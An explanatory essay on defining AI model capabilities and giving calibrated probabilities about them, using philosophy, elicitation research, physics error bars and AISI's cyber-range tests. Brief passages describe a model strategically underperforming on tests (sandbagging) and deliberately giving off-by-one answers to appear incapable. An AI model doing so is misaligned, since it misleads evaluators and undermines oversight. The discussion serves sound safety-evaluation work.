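# Calibrated probabilities about what a finished AI model can and cannot do

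## What does it mean for a finished model to have or lack a capability?

Developers, regulators and outside researchers often need to know whether an existing AI model can do a particular task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or solving a hard mathematics problem. Once training is over, the answer is largely settled, but very often nobody knows it, because no one programmed the abilities in one by one and testing covers only a small fraction of what people might later ask. So people give probabilities, which are calibrated if the claims turn out to be true about as often as stated, so that claims given 30% are true about 30% of the time. Before anyone can score these probabilities, they have to decide which of several possible meanings "the model can do it" has.

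Most of the examples here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set during training. The function takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token that could come next. A separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw a token at random, adds it to the text and repeats. This process is called sampling, and it means the model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A finished model is one whose weights no longer change. People can still change the wording of the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts they pay for, and they can train a copy of the model further (fine-tuning).

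Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. A quick test may reveal less of a model's ability than a more thorough one, and the difference is called the elicitation gap. When a model gets repeated attempts, the usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts; pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy.

### Ability as what would happen if the model "tried"

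In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin give a careful definition: a model can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) later adopted this definition. By "model", Harding and Sharadin mean only the function that the weights compute. They treat sampling settings, prompts, tools and content filters as background conditions, which an evaluator may vary. They admit that this boundary is a convention, and that a model with elaborate enough machinery around it might deserve to count as a new model.

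Their example is an imaginary man named Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He could get one vase right by luck, so to have the ability he must be right reliably. He could also have the ability but fail because the light is bad, so a poor performance does not show that he lacks it. And he could get every vase right for the wrong reason, either because he has memorised these particular vases or because he sorts them by wear and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Language models have also been right for the wrong reason. BERT, an early one, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from its premises, largely by using shortcuts such as counting a conclusion as valid when its words overlapped with the premises.

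Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners work with a simpler idea, that a model can do X if there are some background conditions under which it reliably does X. This definition handles lucky successes and failures caused by poor conditions, but not coincidence. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. Harding and Sharadin therefore require that there be background conditions under which, reliably across questions, the output succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at X.

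"Trying" here requires no will or intention. Under Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test, a model's output should change when the evaluator alters something that matters to the task and stay the same when the alteration doesn't matter. For example, a model that is adding will change its answer to "What is 23 + 34?" if 23 becomes 24, but not if the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model following an instruction to say 57 fails the first half of the test because it still says 57 when the numbers change. The evaluator discards the answers that fail, computes the success rate on the rest, and repeats this under several sets of background conditions.

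The test can miss a capability that a model has, which matters for safety work. A model could compute each sum correctly and then report one more than the true answer. Its output would change with the numbers but not with the phrasing, so it would pass as a sincere attempt at addition, and an evaluator would record an inability to add. Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour alone cannot determine the best explanation of an output, and that evaluators may have to look at a model's internal workings.

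The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) collects long-standing counterexamples to conditional accounts of human ability. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses surely still has the ability to make it. Requiring only that she succeed reliably when she tries handles this case, but leaves open how reliable is reliable enough. In another example, a crystal glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although it would not break if struck. Likewise, a commercial chatbot with a perfect content filter cannot produce harmful text, but the model inside it still can, and a thief who copied the weights would get the model without the filter.

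The hardest case comes from Keith Lehrer. Someone has a pathological aversion to red candy. He would succeed in taking a piece if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to. Harding and Sharadin compare this to a model whose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get it to produce hate speech. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of that model, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. They borrow a repair from the philosophy of language: for an agent to be able to do X, there must be some action practically available to it by which it would do X if it tried that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "practically available" is itself an unexplained notion of ability. Harding and Sharadin answer this for language models in a footnote, where they say that an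 action is available to the extent that the model assigns probability to strings of text that would carry it out. This removes the circularity and makes ability a matter of degree, which seems acceptable. Real safety training is in any case much weaker than the aversion in Lehrer's example, since clever prompts get around it and a little fine-tuning undoes it.

### One mathematics problem, many questions

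Suppose a model solves a particular competition problem in 2% of samples. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. With the same weights, the model therefore has a 2% chance of solving the problem in one attempt, a 73% chance in 64 attempts, and a better than 99.9% chance in 400.

The number of attempts can reverse a comparison between models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares an open model, Qwen3-14B, before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. The trained version scored 2.1 percentage points higher with one attempt and about 4.8 points higher with four to sixteen. With 64 attempts, the original version was ahead, 66.7% to 63.3%. That difference could be a single problem (20 versus 19 out of 30), but *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes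 the same reversal in earlier work once the number of attempts reaches the hundreds.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems the model solves at least once as the number of attempts, k, goes to infinity, for a given depth of interaction. Read literally, this definition is too broad, because plain sampling gives every string some tiny probability. Even a program that draws each token at random, an example from Harding and Sharadin, would eventually solve every problem with a written answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) avoids this with two thresholds on the chance of success. Success is statistically impossible below the lower threshold and reliable above the upper one, and lucky guesses fall in between. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and for some harmful outputs, as Harding and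 Sharadin remark, a single instance may be worrying enough.

A model's measured capability also depends on how questions are worded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) scores models on paraphrases of the same questions in three ways: whether any phrasing gets the right answer, how many do on average, and whether all do. The gap between these scores was widest for middling models and smaller, but still present, for strong ones. An evaluator can also adjust the model's internal activations as it runs, a technique called steering. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used steering to raise the score of a small model, Qwen1.5-7B, on the MATH benchmark from 8.0% to 20.1% without changing its weights. An instruction-trained version of the same model scored 18.2%, even when prompted to reason step by step.

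Tools also change the answer. A model may have no hope of solving a problem that requires checking ten thousand cases if it can only write text, yet the same weights may solve it easily with a programming environment. Fine-tuning on similar problems might raise the 2% to 50%, though it also changes the weights. The user's skill matters too. Sixty-four attempts help little if the user cannot tell which one is right, while a mathematician might spot the correct one or fix a near miss. Harding and Sharadin therefore distinguish "the model can do X" from "this user can do X with the model": inexperienced programmers might be able to make malware with a model even if the model could not make it alone. "Can it solve the problem?" can thus mean several different questions, and each needs its own probability.

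### Why a success shows more than a failure

If "can" means that a model reliably succeeds under some conditions, finding one such set of conditions proves the claim. Refuting it would require testing every prompt, setting and tool, which nobody can do. An early statement of this point appears in *GPT 3* (Gwern, 2020), an essay on trying out OpenAI's language model of that year: "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Gwern argued that many reported failures were the tester's fault. GPT-3's arithmetic improved enormously when the numbers had commas in them, because of how digits were split up in its input. Better prompts raised its score on one benchmark of word meanings from below chance to over 70%. Two critics, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, had used a text-adventure game built on GPT-3 to select questions that the model got wrong. When another researcher gave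 those questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single test result, pass or fail, does not establish whether a model has a capability. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time, and a model can recite a proof from its training data. Success is close to conclusive only when luck and memorization are both implausible, as when a model produces a working attack on a previously unknown software flaw.

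Failures differ in what they reveal about a model. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) traces this to the input, where the word may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters and the failure is more one of perception than of reasoning. Gwern tested a model on parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of ones) and found that the probabilities it assigned to the two answers stayed almost exactly 50:50 however many worked examples the prompt contained. This doesn't prove that the model lacked the capability, but it is better evidence of that than a wrong answer when the right one was almost as probable.

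A claim that a model lacks a capability can be checked if it specifies the conditions. For example, anyone can test the claim that a model "does not solve this problem in 64 attempts with this prompt and no tools." But people who worry about dangerous abilities usually care about a much wider range of conditions than they can test.

### Already in the weights, or added afterwards?

Fine-tuning is a hard case for the definition because it changes the weights. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a different model, and see no difference in kind between tuning an old model and training a new one that starts from the old weights. But they accept that if very little fine-tuning brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) deliberately hid models'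 abilities and found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover them.

Whether an ability is latent or missing matters for misuse: people with small means may be able to surface a latent one, whereas teaching a new one takes more information. From outside the two can look identical, with the same score of zero before training and a rising score during it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell them apart by counting bits. Show the model n training examples in turn. Before each update, record ℓ, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which is large when the answer came as a surprise. Then subtract what the fully trained model would still pay on n fresh examples, at an average of L each:

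excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

The remainder measures how much usable structure the training put into the weights. For a latent ability, it is small relative to the improvement, and each further example adds less. For an ability that has to be taught, the amount added per example can rise at first, because the pieces help only once enough of them are in place. When the ability is latent, a single example can help a lot. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example shows which kind of reply the task calls for.

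Donoway and colleagues summarise companion experiments in which random labels brought the measure close to zero, as expected. A more telling result came when the researchers first taught the model a skill such as multiplication. A task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and the information it needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The measure depends on the training algorithm, and the theory so far covers only fine-tuning on worked examples.

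The multiplication result also suggests why the line between having and lacking a capability is blurred, since a model may have most of the parts of an ability and lack one. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) instead measures the length of the shortest program that, given the model, reaches a target score. For mathematics, translation and instruction following, a few kilobytes could be enough to adapt a model that had completed only its initial training. In other cases strong performance took megabytes or gigabytes, and later training brought the figure below one kilobyte. No particular length separates a capability the model already has from one it lacks, and a long prompt is itself a few kilobytes.

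Balasubramanian and colleagues call an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out and absent if it takes explicit training. Yet they can build a steering direction by comparing a smaller model before and after such training, and the larger model then gains some of what the smaller one learned through steering rather than training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) relies on a comparison between models instead. The method is to fine-tune a small random fraction of a suspect model's weights, do the same to similar models that supposedly lack the behaviour, and see whether the suspect model learns the behaviour more easily.

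Researchers have the same argument about reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that the training may mostly raise the odds of solutions the model could already find, since models without this training catch up when they get enough attempts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) allows that new behaviour may emerge near the edge of what a model can do, and reports that learning from a stronger model does widen the range of problems solved. The tests are too imprecise to settle the dispute. *What Outcome RL Buys* counts a gain as new knowledge only if the original model finished eight attempts at the problem and got all eight wrong. A model with a one-in-twenty chance of success per attempt would get all eight wrong about two times in three.

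### What people can draw out, and what deployment might set off

A model's performance on a test gives a lower bound on what it can do, but safety decisions usually need an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that provides an upper bound, and distinguishes two kinds. Both also require the assumption that the tester's stand-in is at least as dangerous as the person or model it represents.

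Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what people could get from the model by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. A red team stands in for those people, and the bound holds only if the team can get at least as much from the model as they could. Judging this mostly means comparing the two groups' labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch lone terrorists, but they do not outmatch everyone who might tinker with a model whose weights are free to download. Elicitation methods also improve after the test, so the developer has to repeat it.

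Generalization-bounding elicitation concerns the model's own behaviour, specifically the risk that some input in deployment might unlock a dangerous performance that never appeared in testing. The main worry is sandbagging, where a model strategically underperforms on a test. A larger red team does little to address this. The developer needs a stand-in model that behaves as badly as the real one might, and training it on human demonstrations may not be enough. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model trained to copy people could do worse than one that used its own methods.

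## What can a probability mean when the answer is already fixed?

Suppose an evaluator gives a 30% probability to the claim that a finished model solves a certain competition problem in at least half of its attempts, with a stated prompt and no tools. The model's weights no longer change, so the claim is already true or false, and someone who knew everything about the model would give it a probability of 1 or 0. The 30% can therefore seem wrong whichever way the answer turns out.

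The usual reply is that the 30% is a degree of belief. It describes the evaluator's knowledge, which can be incomplete even when the model's abilities are settled. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in *Foresight* (1937), defined degrees of belief through betting. Your probability for a claim is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Inconsistent prices can guarantee a loss. Someone who trades at 30 cents on "the model can" and at 60 cents on "the model can't" will sell both tickets for a total of 90 cents, then have to pay out $1 whichever claim is true. This argument doesn't require the event to be in the future.

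One complication of betting on a settled fact is that the other party may already know the answer. An evaluator who refuses to sell the ticket to one of the developer's engineers at 30 cents may just be wary of what the engineer has seen. So it is best to imagine betting against somebody with the same information. Two people with different information can also reasonably give different probabilities. An engineer who has watched the model solve the problem all week should be close to 100%, while an outsider stays at 30%.

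### An uncomputed digit of pi

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th digit of π. The definition of π fixes this digit, but nobody can come close to computing it, and Yuan suggests that most people will give each possible value a probability of about 1/10. That seems right. Someone who was 90% sure the digit was 7 would be overconfident, even if it turned out to be 7.

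Yet the standard theory rules out this answer. In the statistician Leonard Savage's version, a perfectly consistent person gives probability 1 to every logical truth, and so to every true statement about the digits of π. Savage himself pointed out in 1967 that, to comply with the theory, a person betting on a remote digit would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, proposing to count something as possible for a person as long as that person doesn't know it to be false. Someone can know one fact, and know that it implies a second, without having inferred the second. Inferring it may then change their probabilities, just as an observation would.

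A finished model is a lot like π in this respect. The developer has the weights, which, together with the prompt and the sampling settings, determine how probable every output is. Much of what the developer doesn't know therefore follows from what it already has, and it can find out by running the model. That takes seconds for one prompt but is impossible for all of them. Savage's remark about cost applies here too, since people want a probability when a full investigation would cost more than they can afford. An outsider without the weights is also missing ordinary facts, but can express that uncertainty as a probability too.

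Someone who has computed the digit could win money from anyone who bets at 1/10, just as a better-informed person could in any other bet. This gives the less-informed person no reason to prefer a different probability.

### Three kinds of uncertainty about one problem

Take an evaluator who has not yet tested a model on the competition problem and who considers three success rates possible. The evaluator gives a 50% probability to a rate of practically zero, 30% to a rate of 2%, and 20% to a rate of 60%. These beliefs lead to quite different answers, depending on the question:

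| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Will the next attempt succeed? | 13% |
| Will at least one of the next 64 attempts succeed? | 42% |
| Is the success rate at least 1%? | 50% |
| Is the success rate at least 50%? | 20% |

Now suppose the evaluator runs the model 1,000 times and gets 20 correct answers. This removes most of the ignorance about the success rate, which must be close to 2%. Sampling still involves chance, so the next attempt has about a 2% chance of success, and further testing won't make its result any more predictable. People may still disagree about whether a model that succeeds one time in fifty "can" solve the problem. They disagree about what the word means, since they have the same evidence and expect the same results from any future test.

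A probability attached to a capability claim should express uncertainty about the model's success rate. The claim itself can account for random variation between attempts by specifying a rate, such as "at least half of attempts". Specifying a number of attempts works less well because the result then depends partly on luck. For example, a model with a 2% success rate would fail a test of "at least one success in 64 attempts" about one time in four.

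"Can" is vague, so it has to be defined before anyone gives a probability. A ticket that pays $1 if "the model can solve the problem" has no rule for when to pay. One could estimate the probability that a particular judge would say yes, but that would be a prediction about the judge, and it would change with a different judge. Also, if one person's 30% reflects doubts about the model and another's reflects doubts about the word, the two numbers look the same, but only the first should change after a test. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* likewise requires a well-defined question whenever experts give probabilities for food risks, whether they use a formal method or a quick one.

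### Checking degrees of belief against the facts

A probability that describes what somebody believes can still be tested, but the test takes many claims. A single claim can hardly show that 30% was mistaken, since a 30% claim that turns out to be true is no great surprise. But a person who gives 30% to 200 claims should find that about 60 are true. If the claims are independent, anything from 47 to 73 would be unremarkable, and 90 would show that the person's probabilities were too low. This works equally well for claims that were already true or false when the person judged them. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argues in *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that we can't know how far to trust experts' confidence unless they state it explicitly and it is checked against experience.

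Statisticians who refuse to attach probabilities to fixed quantities can accept this check too. In their view, a 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value 95% of the time, and one can count how often they do.

The check is weak when there are few claims. If a perfectly calibrated person gives ten independent claims a 30% probability each, five or more will come true about 15% of the time. Claims about models are also often not independent. If someone discovers a better way of prompting, fifty claims that a model can't do something may all turn out to be false. Two hundred claims about one model could therefore be weaker evidence of a person's calibration than twenty claims about twenty unrelated models.

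A more basic objection is that the choice of which claims to group is arbitrary. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 30% to each of 100 claims, 50 about mathematics and 50 about hacking, and 30 of them turn out to be true. The forecaster looks perfectly calibrated across all 100, but if 3 of the true claims were about mathematics and 27 about hacking, the actual rates were 6% and 54%, and the forecaster was badly wrong about both subjects. A critic could even group only the true claims, and then anyone who gave them less than 100% would look underconfident.

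The second trick is easy to rule out by grouping forecasts using only information the forecaster could have had when giving the probability, since nobody knew then which claims would come true. Many fair groupings remain, such as by subject, developer or year, and if a critic tries enough of them, the forecasts will look bad in some groups by chance. It therefore helps to choose the groups before the results come in.

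I don't think any rule picks out the one correct group, and the objection is right to that extent.

Still, the decision often suggests which group matters. Someone choosing safeguards against hacking should care about the forecaster's record on hacking claims, and the overall record is of little use.

Real data show the same unevenness. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes a 1969 study in which Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that should have contained the true value half the time. Twice as many true values fell outside the ranges as inside. But Alpert and Raiffa thought that telling everyone to widen their ranges wasn't good enough, because the results varied so much between questions and between people.

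Calibrated probabilities can also be uninformative. A person who gives every claim a 30% probability is calibrated if 30% of the claims are true, but hasn't told anyone which ones. Proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities and also give credit for telling true claims from false ones.

### What happened to physicists' error bars

Physicists have stated their uncertainty about fixed quantities for well over a century. The speed of light was the same in 1900 as it is today, but a physicist in 1900 could only give an estimate and an error bar. Later, better measurements showed whether the error bar was wide enough.

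Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) carried out this check in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986. They compared values from early compilations of particle properties and fundamental constants with much more accurate values from a later compilation, and divided each error by the standard deviation stated for the old value. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, only 2% should be larger than about 2.3 standard deviations. Among 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% had errors that large. In seven other sets, with 14 to 40 estimates each, the figure ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. The ranges that should have held half of the true values also held far fewer than half.

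When Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge in 1912, he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Fifteen years later, his result turned out to be off by 0.6%, three times its stated standard deviation. In another case that Henrion and Fischhoff describe, six measurements of a quantity in particle physics made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but more accurate ones later differed from them by about seven standard deviations, so the early agreement had been poor evidence that the measurements were right.

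Something similar happened with the speed of light. Measurements between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the modern one. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) suggests that such errors can persist because people are more likely to look for mistakes in a result that surprises them than in one they expected.

Laboratories can't fairly be expected to include every conceivable problem in their error bars, but physicists also published recommended values that were supposed to take all the uncertainties into account. According to *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a review draft from the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP), the error bars on the recommended speed of light excluded today's best value for about 25 years. These bars covered one standard deviation, so they should miss about a third of the time, and a single miss would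 mean little. A run of 25 years is harder to excuse, although successive recommendations used much of the same data, so they were hardly independent.

A philosophical worry about the method is that the later value is itself only an estimate. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) discusses how nobody can compare a measurement with the true value directly, so people judge its accuracy by later corrections. The speed of light no longer has this problem, because the metre's definition now depends on it, and the Particle Data Group (2025) lists it as exactly 299,792,458 metres per second. For other quantities, the comparison is reasonable if the newer value is much more precise. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) describes follow-up work that required the new uncertainty to be at least four times smaller than the old one, and that again found far more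 large errors than a bell curve would give.

Journals may prefer surprising results, but Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, provides good evidence that such selection can't be the only explanation. Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared measurements of the same quantity in pairs, which doesn't require knowing the true value. If the uncertainties were well judged and the errors bell-shaped, 4.6% of pairs should disagree by more than two standard uncertainties. Instead, 16% did in particle physics, 18% in medicine and 22% for physical constants. The rate was highest, at 35%, in studies where several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected value or each other's results. Those studies left no room for selective publication. In the other fields, knowing the expected answer may have made the stated uncertainties look more accurate than they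 were.

Experience did not obviously solve the problem. Shlyakhter followed successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime and found that the errors shrank over the years, but the error bars shrank too, so the errors remained as large relative to them as before. One reason is that researchers can only allow for the problems they think of. Bailey gives an example of an "unknown unknown" from a large particle collider near Geneva. For its first five years, nobody considered that local trains might affect measurements of the Z boson's mass. Then researchers discovered that current leaking from the railway was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe.

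An evaluator who says that a model can't do something is in a similar position, with an untried prompt or tool in place of the trains. The main difference is that a measurement of a constant can be too high or too low, whereas better elicitation mostly turns a "can't" into a "can". So the physicists' record is a reason to expect overconfidence about capabilities, but their numbers don't apply to AI evaluations.

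### Settled facts compared with future events

There is only limited evidence on whether people judge settled facts better or worse than future events. In one experiment, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, which was a settled fact. They were right 53% of the time, but their average confidence was 68%. In another, people predicted whether 12 stocks would rise or fall. They were right 47% of the time, with an average confidence of 65%. People were about equally overconfident in both experiments, but the tasks differed in too many ways for a proper comparison.

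In Shlyakhter's data, large errors are more common in projections than in physical measurements. The projections include the United Nations' 1972 projections of countries' populations in 1985 and official projections of American energy use. Shlyakhter fitted the same family of curves to all the data. On those curves, an error of more than three standard deviations happens about 32% of the time for the projections and about 10% of the time for the measurements, compared with 0.3% for the bell curve. But the projections came as low and high scenarios with no probability attached, so Shlyakhter had to assume that each range was meant to hold the true value 68% of the time. Some of the gap may come from that assumption.

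Myron Rothbart and Mark Snyder reported in 1970 that people guessing a die roll were more confident, and bet more, before the roll than after it, when the die had landed but was still hidden, even though the odds were the same. In *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (2017), David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Gülden Ülkümen found that people gave probabilities closer to 0 or 1 when they thought of an event as knowable in principle, and more moderate ones when they thought of it as random. The more extreme judgements better distinguished events that happened from those that didn't, but could be less well calibrated.

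These findings conflict, perhaps because nobody knows anything useful about a hidden die, while people who judge knowable events often know something and rely on it too much. A model's abilities are knowable in principle, and the people judging them usually know something relevant. The second finding therefore seems the better guide, and it would predict probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

When a fact is already settled, forecasters may also have heard the answer, which can bias their probabilities. In experiments Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had been told how a historical episode ended rated that ending as more probable than people who hadn't been told, and were largely unaware of the effect. An evaluator who has heard that a model solved a problem can't reliably reconstruct the probability they would have given beforehand, so a fair check needs probabilities that people wrote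 down before they learned the result.

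## What should a probability claim about a capability say?

Suppose an evaluator writes that there is "a 10% chance that this model can attack industrial systems." Nobody could settle that claim, because the evaluator hasn't specified which copy of the model, what sort of system, how much help the model gets or how often the attack has to work.

### How AISI worded a failure

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Some of the tests used two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to chain together many steps of an attack. AISI calls them "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the first as a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the second as a 7-step attack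 on an industrial control system.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warns against concluding from this failure that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary IT sections.

AISI was just as careful in describing the success, writing that the model was "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also gave the budget, 100 million tokens per attempt, and said it expected a larger one to produce better results.

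AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or saved copy of the model's weights. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. That doesn't prove that the earlier checkpoint could have done it, since the weights were different. But both were called Claude Mythos Preview, so people could now dispute the outcome of a bet that "Claude Mythos Preview can't complete Cooling Tower".

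The shared name caused confusion. Some people said Mythos Preview was hardly better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while others called it a big advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the first group were relying partly on tests of the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, whereas the later version was well ahead of it.

### The parts of a claim

To make the claim "The model cannot attack industrial systems" testable, an evaluator should first name the checkpoint and say whether it still has the safety training that makes it refuse harmful requests. If it does, a failure may show only that the model refused.

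The evaluator next has to fix a set of tasks, such as 20 simulated attacks. If the claim is about industrial equipment, each attack should start inside the control network, so that trouble getting past the office computers doesn't determine the result. They also have to choose a success level, such as completing at least half of the attempts.

A claim with a success level contains two percentages that are easy to mix up, the success rate and the forecaster's confidence in it. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applied to AISI's own setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, and to tasks similar to those it had tested. This is unusually precise, but the 80% is a success rate and doesn't measure how sure AISI is of the estimate.

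The elicitation budget should cover tools, staff time and any fine-tuning as well as tokens. The claim should also specify who does the elicitation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, describes one type of attacker who might steal a model's weights: roughly ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A claim about misuse could specify the testers in the same way.

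The settling rule needs to require enough attempts that luck is unlikely to determine the result. Suppose the claim requires a model to succeed in at least half of its attempts, and its true success rate is 40%. The model would still meet that threshold 37% of the time with 10 independent attempts, but less than 1% of the time with 200.

Two dates are necessary as well. The date of the estimate shows what the evaluator could have known, and the deadline limits which elicitation methods count. With invented numbers, the whole claim might read:

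> On 1 December, the evaluator gives a 15% probability that this checkpoint, with its refusals removed, will succeed in at least half of its 200 attempts at these 20 simulated attacks. Ten experienced security testers will first have three months to improve its prompts and tools. An outside laboratory will then run each attack ten times by 1 June, allowing up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The claim is void if nobody runs the test.

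The original sentence was a flat denial. In the new one, the evaluator says the denial is probably right at this budget but gives a 15% chance that it is wrong.

Even this claim is only about simulations. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that a failed test is reassuring only if a model that can't do the test task also can't do the dangerous one. Cooling Tower did not meet that condition, because an attacker who already had access to the control equipment, or who could get through the IT sections without the model's help, might not need the skill that the model lacked. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish such assumptions and explain why they think they have considered all the ways a model could do harm and have drawn out its full abilities. They say that if a developer can't justify the assumptions, nobody should infer anything beyond the specific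 tests.

That seems too strict, because an evaluator can be unsure of an assumption and still learn something from the test. Suppose the model fails, and the evaluator is 80% sure that the simulations are a good guide to real plants. The evaluator puts the probability that the model can attack a real plant at 2% if they are a good guide and 15% if they aren't. The overall probability is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%. About two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that the simulations are a poor guide, so building better ones would probably help more than running the same ones again. The 80% may be a rough guess, but writing it down lets other people dispute it.

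### From a single number to a curve

The limit of 100 million tokens is arbitrary, and some attackers will use more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends plotting a model's success rate against the token budget, because if the curve was still rising when the test stopped, the score is only a lower bound. An evaluator can also plot the probability that the model reaches the required success level against the budget.

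In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, as AISI reports. Suppose that cheap runs of our 20 attacks, at 10 million tokens each, succeed 20% of the time. The model then needs another 30 points to reach half, but the evaluator doesn't know how many points each doubling will add:

- If it adds 10 points, the model needs three doublings, or 80 million tokens. The evaluator gives this a 15% probability.
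- If it adds 5 points, the model needs six doublings, or 640 million tokens. The evaluator gives this 25%.
- If it adds only 2 points, the model needs fifteen doublings, or about 330 billion tokens. The evaluator gives this the remaining 60%.

| Tokens per attempt | Probability that the model succeeds at least half the time |
|---|---|
| 10 million | under 1% |
| 100 million | 15% |
| 1 billion | 40% |
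| 10 billion | 40% |

A real curve would be smoother, since the evaluator would consider many more possibilities. If B is the smallest budget at which the model reaches the success level, the curve gives the probability that B ≤ b for each budget b. The curve can't fall as the budget grows, because a team can always leave part of a larger budget unspent. It may never reach 100%, since the model may not reach the success level at any budget.

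The claim "The model cannot attack industrial systems" now has a probability of 85% at a budget of 100 million tokens and 60% at a billion. Readers can look up the probability for the budget that worries them. Someone worried about both lone amateurs and professional teams would need a separate curve of probability against budget for each.

### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

Most people would rather say "unlikely" than "15%", because words feel more natural. An old CIA survey asked intelligence analysts and the policy officials who read their reports what odds they attached to such words. In both groups, the most common answer for "unlikely" was 20%, but about one person in five gave odds that weren't close to that.

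Some organisations have tried to solve this by giving each word an official probability range. American intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scale adopted by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments.

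| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |

"Unlikely" means different probabilities on different scales. An American analyst can use it for a 40% chance, which is too high for the IPCC's definition. An IPCC author can use it for a 3% chance, which is "remote" or "almost no chance" on the American scale. On NATO's scale, it means 10–40%.

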